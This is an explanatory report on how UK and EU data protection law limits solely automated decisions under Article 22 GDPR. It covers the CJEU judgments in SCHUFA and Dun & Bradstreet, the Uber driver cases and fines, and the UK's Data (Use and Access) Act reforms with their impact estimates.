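# Changes to the limits on automated decisions in UK and EU data protection law since 2024

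## What the law required before the reforms

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. In the European Union, the main law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy of it after leaving the EU. Most of the regulation deals with how organisations collect, store and use data, but Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, a job application or a welfare benefit.

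The UK replaced Article 22 from 5 February 2026 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the EU the article remains in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it, and in October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that restores much of the old wording. Whether people are losing protection, and how fast, depends on how much they had. Lawyers disagreed about that for years because the text of Article 22 doesn't make clear whether it bans the automated decisions it covers or only lets people refuse them.

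### The text of Article 22

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the data subject is the person the data is about. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6, such as consent, contract, public task or the controller's legitimate interests. Article 22 applies in addition to that requirement.

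Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives the data subject a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Much of what these words meant in practice comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted the final version in February 2018.

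The Working Party described a legal effect as a change to someone's rights or status, such as the cancellation of a contract, the denial of child or housing benefit, or refusal of entry to a country. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The Working Party took it to cover decisions about access to credit, health services, jobs and university places. It thought most targeted advertising did not have a similarly significant effect, but it allowed for exceptions, such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, who may take one and go further into debt.

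The second paragraph of Article 22 lifts the restriction in three cases.

The contract exception covers a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller. In the Working Party's view, the exception does not apply if the controller could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. The Working Party suggests that it might apply to an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find the suitable candidates without an automated first sift.

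A decision is also allowed if EU or national law authorises it and that law provides suitable safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The last exception is the data subject's explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires the controller to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The UK set these out in section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which required the controller to notify the person in writing that the decision was solely automated. The person then had one month to ask the controller to reconsider it or take a new decision that was not solely automated. Recital 71 adds a right to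 an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding on their own, and Article 22 contains no such right. Articles 13 to 15 do require controllers to tell people that such decision-making exists and give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

The fourth paragraph sets a stricter rule for special category data, which the law treats as sensitive and which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion and biometric identification. Even if a decision is necessary for a contract or falls under another of the three exceptions, the controller may base it on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

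### Where the rule came from

France limited automated decisions as early as 1978, in its data protection law, the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*. The law opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. In the translation reproduced in *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), section 2 barred courts from basing any appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for such an appraisal. Section 3 entitled people to know and dispute the data and the logic that an organisation used against them.

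Portugal and Spain adopted similar provisions in the early 1990s. The idea then became Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, at France's insistence. Article 15 required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of them, such as creditworthiness or conduct. The GDPR dropped the quoted phrase, and scholars dispute whether the right is still limited to processing that evaluates people. The Working Party thought it was not, and treated a fine based purely on speed camera evidence as an automated decision even though nobody has profiled the driver.

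Bygrave quotes the reasons the European Commission gave while the Directive was in draft. In 1990, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It argued that an institution that decides solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow" deprives that person of any chance to influence the outcome. In 1992, it added that an official may give software output too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. Bygrave reads a concern for human dignity into both passages.

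Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, find little of this persuasive. They think the rule rests on an assumption that machines decide worse than people, and reply that people tire, rely on rules of thumb and carry biases, while automated systems already do better in many tasks. In their view, lawmakers who care about the quality of decisions should regulate it directly. This is a fair answer to anyone who defends Article 22 on grounds of accuracy, but it does not answer the Commission's 1990 argument, which concerns whether the person had any say and would hold even if the machine were always right. On dignity, they argue that the way to respect people is to let them choose between a human and a machine.

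### A ban or a right

The main dispute about Article 22 of the GDPR is whether it bans solely automated decisions, with three exceptions, or gives people a right to object to them. If it is a ban, a controller to whom no exception applies may not use the system at all, and risks a fine even if no one is harmed. If it is a right, the controller may automate decisions, but must decide by other means for anyone who objects, unless an exception applies. A company whose only justification is its own legitimate interests, which are not one of the exceptions, can therefore make solely automated decisions only if Article 22 is a right, and only about people who have not objected.

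The 1995 Directive let national legislators choose whether to prohibit such automated decisions or give people a right to object to them. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited them, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy mixed the two approaches. UK law before the GDPR was therefore less restrictive than that of several neighbouring countries.

The wording and placement of Article 22(1) favour reading it as a right rather than a prohibition. It grants "the right" in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject. Thouvenin and colleagues, who take this view, add that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to inform people about the decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", which would be odd if those decisions were unlawful. They also point out that the EU's AI Act, then in draft,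 would allow most AI systems subject to conditions, including systems that score credit or select job applicants.

The consent exception, however, suggests that Article 22 is a prohibition. If the article merely let people object, anyone content with an automated decision could stay silent, and no controller would need explicit consent. Thouvenin and colleagues concede that this argument is powerful. The Working Party relied on it in 2018, when it concluded that Article 22 is a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they act. It also cited recital 71, which says such decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases and so implies that they are otherwise forbidden. It answered the argument from the chapter heading by noting that the same chapter contains duties, such as the duty to inform, that controllers owe without being asked.

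Neither reading fits every provision. Supporters of a ban have to treat the cross-reference in the information duties as loose drafting, while supporters of a right have to treat an entire exception as redundant. The second problem seems larger, and most scholars favoured the ban. The Working Party's guidelines were only advisory, so they could not settle the question. The Court of Justice of the EU settled it in December 2023 by interpreting the rule as a prohibition.

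Under either reading, the rule was narrow. Bygrave compared the 1995 version to a house of cards, because it applied to a decision only if several conditions were all met. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) thought Article 22 was stronger as written but doubted that it would change much in practice.

### What counted as a human decision

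The easiest condition of Article 22 to avoid is that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. If a controller involves a person before the decision is made, Article 22 may no longer apply, and the controller then needs neither an exception nor the safeguards that go with one. Whether it applies depends on what that person does.

The Working Party considered a decision solely automated if a person routinely applied a machine's output without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a member of staff reviews what is in effect a system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision falls outside the article. The Working Party also expected controllers to record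 how much human involvement there was, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

Article 22(3) gives humans a different role: if the data subject asks, a human reviews a decision that a machine has already made. The Working Party set much the same standard for this reviewer, who should have the authority and capability to change the decision. It also said the review should be thorough and consider any new information from the data subject. As good practice, it suggested providing a link to an appeals process when the decision is made, with agreed timescales and a named contact.

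These tests are sensible but hard to check from outside. The Working Party set no minimum time per case and gave no measure of how often a genuine reviewer should disagree with the automated result. It also did not directly answer the concern the Commission raised in 1992, because an official with full authority to overrule a score may still defer to it every time.

### The police rule and the UK's copy of the GDPR

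The GDPR does not cover police forces and other authorities that investigate or prosecute crime. Directive 2016/680, a separate law of the same date, governs their use of personal data. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exception for contract or consent. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of special category data.

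The UK implemented the main prohibition in section 49 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, under which a controller "may not take a significant decision based solely on automated processing" unless a law required or authorised it. Section 50 required the controller to notify the person affected in writing. That person then had a month to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or make a new one, and the controller had a further month to respond. These provisions seem to have had little practical effect at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its guidance *Right not to be subject to automated decision making* that law enforcement bodies rarely used solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes.

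Those who read Article 22 as a ban also took the police rule as evidence of what the EU had meant throughout. Thouvenin and colleagues concluded instead that Article 22 was not a ban, because legislators who had plainly prohibited automated decisions by the police chose different words for everyone else. But they record in their footnotes that the preamble to the police directive uses the phrase "right not to be subject" to such decisions. This weakens their argument, because it shows that the same legislators used the language of a right for something they had plainly prohibited.

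Since a directive works through national legislation, the police rule was already in a UK statute when the country left the EU. The GDPR had applied directly, so it needed legislation to remain in UK law. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Article 22*, section 3 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 retained the GDPR, and further regulations adapted it from 1 January 2021, when it became the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, or UK GDPR. Article 22 kept its structure, and controllers in the UK and the EU worked under essentially the same rule for another five years.

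### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies online for a loan. The lender's system combines the details on the form with a credit score and a record of past arrears. The total is below the lender's threshold, so the system sends a refusal within seconds, without any employee having seen the application.

A lender that refuses online credit applications solely by automated means needs an exception to Article 22, because recital 71 gives such a refusal as a typical example of a decision with a significant enough effect. The lender will probably rely on the contract exception, and must then be able to show that automation is necessary for deciding whether to lend. This is easier for a firm with many small applications than for one with a few large ones. If the lender can't show this, it can ask applicants for explicit consent. Its legitimate interest in cheap and quick decisions is not enough,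 at least if Article 22 is a ban. If the system uses health data, the lender will in practice need explicit consent even if the contract exception applies.

The lender also had to tell the applicant that the decision would be automated and on what basis it would be made. In the Working Party's credit example, the lender lists the main factors, such as the details on the form, earlier arrears and public insolvency records. It also says where the information came from and gives a contact for reconsideration. If the applicant replied that the arrears belonged to someone else with the same name, an employee with the power to reverse the refusal had to re-examine the whole case. The employee could still refuse the loan, because Article 22 did not give anyone a right to it.

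In its 1992 commentary, which Bygrave quotes, the Commission accepted that lenders could approve loans on a score alone. If the score was negative, it wanted safeguards, such as delaying the final answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Article 22 does not require that delay. Under the contract exception, the refusal takes effect at once, and a person reviews it only if the applicant asks.

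## How courts and regulators applied the rule up to 2025

Unlike the lender in the example above, many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it harder to say who decided. The agency can argue that it only supplies a number, and the bank that an employee looked at the number before refusing the loan. If both are right, nobody has made a solely automated decision and Article 22 does not apply. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered this arrangement in its first ruling on Article 22, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters noted in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

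### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, tells its clients how likely a consumer is to meet payment commitments. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

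OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The decision was solely automated because SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. It affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

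Under this reasoning, the agency's score is itself the decision, so the bank employee's role matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, a court would have to examine what the employee did, and a plausible review could take the case outside Article 22. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender, which might have to, generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

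As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out, the score counted as a decision because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on it. The CJEU took that finding as given and set no threshold for "strongly". The same score could therefore be a decision when sold to a bank that always follows it, but only information when sold to a bank that often doesn't, and the agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to a company that both calculates the score and employs the reviewer, because the argument about a gap in protection concerned cases with three parties.

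The lawyer Ruth Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies now had to comply with Article 22 themselves. Other businesses may have to do so too. The legal news service DataGuidance reported in *Hamburg* that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for a human decision. On this view, a firm that sells rankings of job applicants or fraud scores for insurance claims could be making decisions about people it never deals with.

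In the same judgment, the CJEU read Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore lawful only if one of the three exceptions covered it. The contract exception is hard to apply to a credit agency, because the agency usually has no contract with the people it scores. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and doubted that it did, because the provision regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, so its ruling that Article 22 applied to SCHUFA did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken it.

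### What explanation a person is owed

OQ had wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated her score, but the CJEU did not decide in its 2023 judgment how much SCHUFA had to tell her. It answered that question in a later case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her automatically and found that she was not creditworthy enough.

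CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused, saying the agency had already disclosed enough. The agency had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK had to sue again, and the Vienna court that heard this second case found it odd that the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit.

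An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

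The CJEU required less than that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but much more than CK had received. It derived a "genuine right to an explanation" from Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision, as Article 22(3) allows, unless they understand the reasons for it. However complex its system, the controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

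A controller that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court instead of simply withholding it. The authority or court weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access wherever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment firmly established a legal right to an explanation, which the GDPR mentions expressly only in recital 71. Most people would find an account of what would have changed the result more useful than a formula, but it is harder for them to verify because only someone with access to the system can test it. On the usual view, the right still applies only when Article 22 does. In *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) found that regulators and courts generally required this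 information only for decisions covered by Article 22, although the Austrian authority had once ordered a company to explain a marketing score. The CJEU had paused CK's case until it decided OQ's. Without the judgment in OQ's case, the agency could have argued that the phone operator had made the decision and that the agency therefore owed no explanation.

In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examined disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and concluded that many questions about the right's scope and content remained unanswered.

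### Claims of human review

The CJEU did not explain in either judgment what a person must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. National courts had to decide this, and the most detailed dispute concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention and dismissed the drivers' claim, according to the law firm De Clercq in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court accepted Uber's account because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The drivers would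 have found it difficult to contest, since they couldn't see what happened inside the company.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2023. The WageIndicator Foundation, which collects rulings on platform work, summarises the case in *April 2023*. Uber maintained that staff in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. The court found no evidence that this review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". No one had heard the drivers before Uber closed their accounts. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, stressed that the appeal judges had rejected a defence based on "humans in the loop".

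Uber described its process in much the same way to both courts. The first court accepted the description without proof, but the second wanted evidence that the staff had influenced the outcome. Whether a court requires such evidence matters more for Article 22 than any definition of meaningful involvement, because only the controller has the records that would show whether its reviewers ever change an outcome.

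The same court decided two related cases that day. WageIndicator records that drivers in one case wanted to know how Uber matches them with passengers, sets fares in advance and calculates average ratings, and that drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked in the other about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The court found largely in the drivers' favour (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*).

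In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling to give the drivers their information. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the penalty concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by the drivers' union ADCU, includes a warning about a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments become serious about enforcement.

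In Austria, a controller succeeded with the argument that failed for Uber. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed an algorithm that estimates jobseekers' prospects and sorts them into categories to help its advisers. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on the system on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, and Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) explore the connection in *Automated Administrative Decisions*. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned an earlier judgment and called for a fresh review, and in September 2025 the lower court concluded that the ban did not apply. An employers' organisation, the IOE, wrote in *Austria* that the Supreme Administrative Court had confirmed that the algorithm makes automated decisions under Article 22, but this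 seems too strong.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the lower court's reasons. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before making an assessment. They were trained to judge prospects independently and explicitly authorised to correct the algorithm's values, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. This is a far better record than Uber's. But these facts describe what advisers could do, while SCHUFA depended on what banks did in almost all cases. Advisers who can correct a score may still seldom do so, and experiments on human reviewers suggest that this is a real risk.

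### How many cases, and how many fines

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published the broadest count of cases in May 2022. Its *FPF Report* draws on more than 70 items from 18 European countries, the UK and the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions. Nineteen were court rulings, an average of about one per country, although the rule covers lending, recruitment and welfare benefits. The other 50 or more included opinions and general guidance as well as enforcement decisions, so regulators acted against someone in only some of them. Some items predate the GDPR.

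Some cases concerned schools that used facial recognition to control access and attendance, universities that monitored online exams, and public bodies that used software to distribute benefits and detect tax fraud. Others concerned credit scoring, screening job applications, managing platform workers and moderating social networks.

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, who worked on the survey, said the threshold for Article 22 was high but that courts and regulators had often found that a system met it. To decide whether human involvement was real, regulators asked who could reverse an outcome, what internal policies required and whether staff had learned to consider anything besides the algorithm's recommendation. The Portuguese authority's decision on a university's exam-monitoring software is one example. To judge whether a decision had a significant effect, regulators considered how long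 the effect lasted, whether the system used sensitive data and whether the person lost income.

When a system did not meet the Article 22 threshold, for example because the controller had added a reviewer, regulators could still apply the rest of the GDPR, including its requirements of a lawful basis, fairness and accuracy. Many of the successful cases in the survey therefore do not depend on Article 22.

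Case counts cannot show how often controllers avoided Article 22 by using a nominal human reviewer. People who are told that an employee made the decision have little reason to complain under a rule about automated decisions. Those who do complain must usually rely on the controller's account of how the decision was made, as the drivers did in 2021.

For years, fines changed little. The Italian authority faulted the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not checking that the decisions they used to manage riders were accurate. The largest penalty came only in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes the decision. Uber's system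 had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found that this broke the ban in Article 22 and that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

The case began in 2020, when the French data protection authority, the CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks the fine second only to the €1.2 billion that Ireland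 imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers.

The Dutch regulator's 825 million euro fine on Uber is strong evidence that regulators sometimes take Article 22 seriously, but it came six years after the complaint, and Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines on the company were still unresolved at the time of writing.

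### The position in the UK

There is less evidence about the UK. The Future of Privacy Forum's total includes the UK but does not measure the ICO's activity separately. Some of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam had worked in the UK and belonged to a British union, but they sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, so their success shows little about enforcement by British authorities.

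UK law had begun to diverge from EU law before the main CJEU judgments on automated decisions. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, CJEU rulings made after the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts, although the courts may take them into account. In 2024, a British credit agency could therefore still argue that its scores were not decisions, an argument a German agency had already lost at the CJEU. The CJEU's February 2025 ruling on the right to an explanation did not bind UK courts either.

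### How much protection there was to lose

The evidence up to 2022 suggests that regulators seldom enforced Article 22 and controllers could easily avoid it. Court rulings were few, and a company could defeat a claim with an uncontested description of its own staff. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to learn whether the rule applied, and CK had still not received a proper explanation more than five years after winning in court. Even the law's admirers could not say precisely what it covered. The legal scholar Adams-Prassl noted a "surprising lack of clarity" in how the ban applied, despite extensive academic discussion. On these facts alone, one would expect a weaker rule to change little in practice.

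The judgments from 2023 onwards suggest that courts were making the rule considerably stronger. The Amsterdam appeal judges demanded evidence of human review, and the CJEU confirmed the ban, extended it to companies that supply scores and required explanations that people can use. A collective action against Uber seeks to take the rule further. The foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. If the claim succeeds, the rule would cover the company's everyday operations as well as dismissals.

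The two accounts are compatible, because the first mostly concerns enforcement and the second concerns the law, but they lead to different measures of loss. A looser rule takes away little of what people had actually obtained by 2025, but it could take away a good deal of what the judgments entitled them to, including protections that hardly anyone had yet had time to use. The second measure seems fairer for the EU, where the judgments were binding and the Commission proposed to reword the article only nine months after the ruling on explanations. It fits the UK less well, because courts there never had to follow those judgments and the government's plans to change the rule dated from 2021.

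## How the UK came to change its rule, 2021 to 2025

In March 2021, two months after the UK GDPR took effect, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, said that Britain should take a "slightly less European approach" to data privacy, according to Computing's *Government report on overhauling GDPR alarms privacy campaigners*. Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked three Conservative MPs to propose regulatory changes that would promote innovation, growth and competitiveness after Brexit. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, chaired their group, the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform. Its final report of 16 June 2021 recommended removing Article 22 because the group thought the article was holding back the country's AI industry, Computer Weekly reported.

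The taskforce called Article 22 "burdensome, costly, and impractical" and wanted to replace it with a test of legitimate or public interest, along with ICO guidance telling controllers to consider the interests of the person concerned. If Article 22 was a ban, the new test would have given most businesses a justification they lacked. Panopticon's *TIGRR Warning*, a post on a barristers' blog, accepted that Article 22 was imperfect but said the taskforce had overlooked the lack of accountability the article was meant to address.

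### The consultation and the 2022 decision

On 10 September 2021, the government opened a ten-week consultation on data protection law, "Data: a new direction". Question 1.5.17, which Statewatch reproduces, asked how far people agreed with the taskforce that the government should remove Article 22 and permit solely automated decisions on any lawful basis. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, noted in *Removing the right to human review* that the government was gathering evidence on this point and had not yet proposed a change. The group argued that Article 22 had helped people obtain remedies for unfair decisions and that the government should build on it.

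In its *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"* (2021), the ICO argued that the UK would get the economic benefits of digital growth only if people trusted organisations with their data. It also wanted Article 22 to cover more than solely automated decisions. The ICO and the taskforce had recommended opposite changes to the article within four months of each other. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later cited the ICO's advice on Article 22 in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024).

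The consultation drew 2,924 responses. The UK government acknowledged in its response, *Data: a new direction* (2022), that the "vast majority" of those who answered the question opposed removing Article 22. It gave no percentage and warned that the people who chose to answer a question did not necessarily represent the public. Many respondents called human review a key safeguard. Some thought removing the article would damage the UK's reputation as a trustworthy place to automate decisions.

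In June 2022 the government dropped the idea of removing Article 22 and decided instead to recast it as "a right to specific safeguards, rather than as a general prohibition". Controllers would be able to automate most decisions as long as they offered protections such as human review. This would protect people less than either of the earlier readings of Article 22, because in most cases the controller would need no exception, and the person could challenge an automated decision after it was made but could not insist on another method.

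The consultation had a limited effect. Respondents had mainly defended human review, and the government kept it. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch wrote in *Response to data law "reform" plans* (2022) that the government still meant to scrap hard-won rights. A commentator in the Law Society Gazette thought Article 22 had never been a strong protection.

### Two bills that failed

The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022, then replaced it with a second version in March 2023. When the second bill was at committee stage in the Lords in March 2024, its clause 14 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with new Articles 22A to 22D. These set out the safeguards and gave ministers power to change parts of the regime by regulation.

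Peers objected to that power in particular. Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) records that on 27 March Clement-Jones wanted ministers to be able to add safeguards but not remove or vary them. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a Labour opposition spokesperson, joined him in proposing that no regulation should reduce the protections in Article 22C. They were following a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines ministers' delegated powers, according to the list of amendments in the UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*.

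Labour had also criticised the clause itself. At the bill's second reading in the Lords, Lord Knight said the clause weakened "the already limited safeguards" on automated decisions, especially at work, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account by Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data.

Automated decisions were a small part of the economic case for the Conservative legislation. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, found in its 2022 opinion, *Data Reform Bill*, that most of the direct savings to business came from reducing the burden of subject access requests, in which people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. That reduction accounted for £59.1 million of the savings a year.

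The second bill was still in the Lords when the government called the 2024 general election, and it fell.

### What Labour kept and what it dropped

After winning the election, Labour introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 23 October 2024. Baroness Jones, now a minister, told the Lords that the government had removed measures "watering down the accountability framework". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, these included Conservative plans to cut requirements for records and data protection impact assessments, make it easier to refuse vexatious access requests, and replace data protection officers with "senior responsible individuals".

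These changes concern other parts of the law, but they also matter for automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party expected controllers to record in their impact assessments how much human involvement there was. CK and the drivers in the Netherlands used access rights to try to find out how companies had assessed them. By dropping the Conservative plans, Labour left people better able to discover a bad automated decision.

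Clause 80 of Labour's Data (Use and Access) Bill again replaced the ban in Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and it kept the ministerial power to define "meaningful human involvement". The Observatory concluded that Labour had retained the earlier approach to automated decisions. The Open Rights Group complained in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI harms* that the bill rehashed many of its predecessor's provisions.

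### The savings the government expected

In its impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated the benefits of clause 80, the Article 22 reform, only together with those of two related measures, one on explaining AI systems and one on when profiling triggers the safeguards. DSIT expected the three measures to save businesses £7.0 million a year in compliance costs and to add £14.8 million a year to output through higher productivity. The total of £21.8 million is about 1.3 per cent of the £1,732 million in annual benefits it expected from the whole Act.

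Almost all of the compliance saving, £6.9 million, comes from lower spending on legal advice. DSIT started with about 835,000 businesses that use both personal data and AI, and counted only the 13 per cent that do not find the ICO's guidance clear. It assumed that each spends £1,278 a year on legal advice, the price of four hours of a lawyer's time and two of a clerk's, or £139 million in total. It then assumed that 20 per cent of this spending was on matters covered by the reforms and that clearer law would cut that part by a quarter, which would save each business 5 per cent, or about £64 a year.

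This estimate rests on weak assumptions. DSIT assumed that every business confused by the guidance pays for legal advice every year. When it calculated savings from a different reform, on legitimate interests, it counted only the 6 per cent of businesses that had sought legal advice on data protection in the past year. If only 6 per cent of the confused businesses paid for advice, the saving would be about £0.4 million, although they may well seek advice more often than others. In one place, DSIT also described the 20 per cent figure as referring to advice on using personal data to make AI systems more accurate, which has little to do with whether a person reviews a decision. DSIT's own range for the compliance savings is £0.7 million to £19.4 million.

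To estimate the productivity gain, DSIT identified 5,678 businesses that use AI, find the GDPR unclear and say that it has stopped them introducing a new or improved product. It assumed that a tenth of them, 568 businesses, would change what they do. It applied findings from academic studies, including one in which firms that made much more use of online data were 8 per cent more productive. The gain comes to roughly £26,000 a year for each of the 568. But the studies concern data use and AI in general, so they can't show how much a firm gains when it no longer needs an exception to automate a decision about someone.

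Neither calculation includes what a company might save on staff by letting software decide, so the true gain to business could be larger. DSIT also put no monetary value on the effects on privacy, trust and individual rights, so the total excludes the harm to a person who loses a job or a loan through a bad decision.

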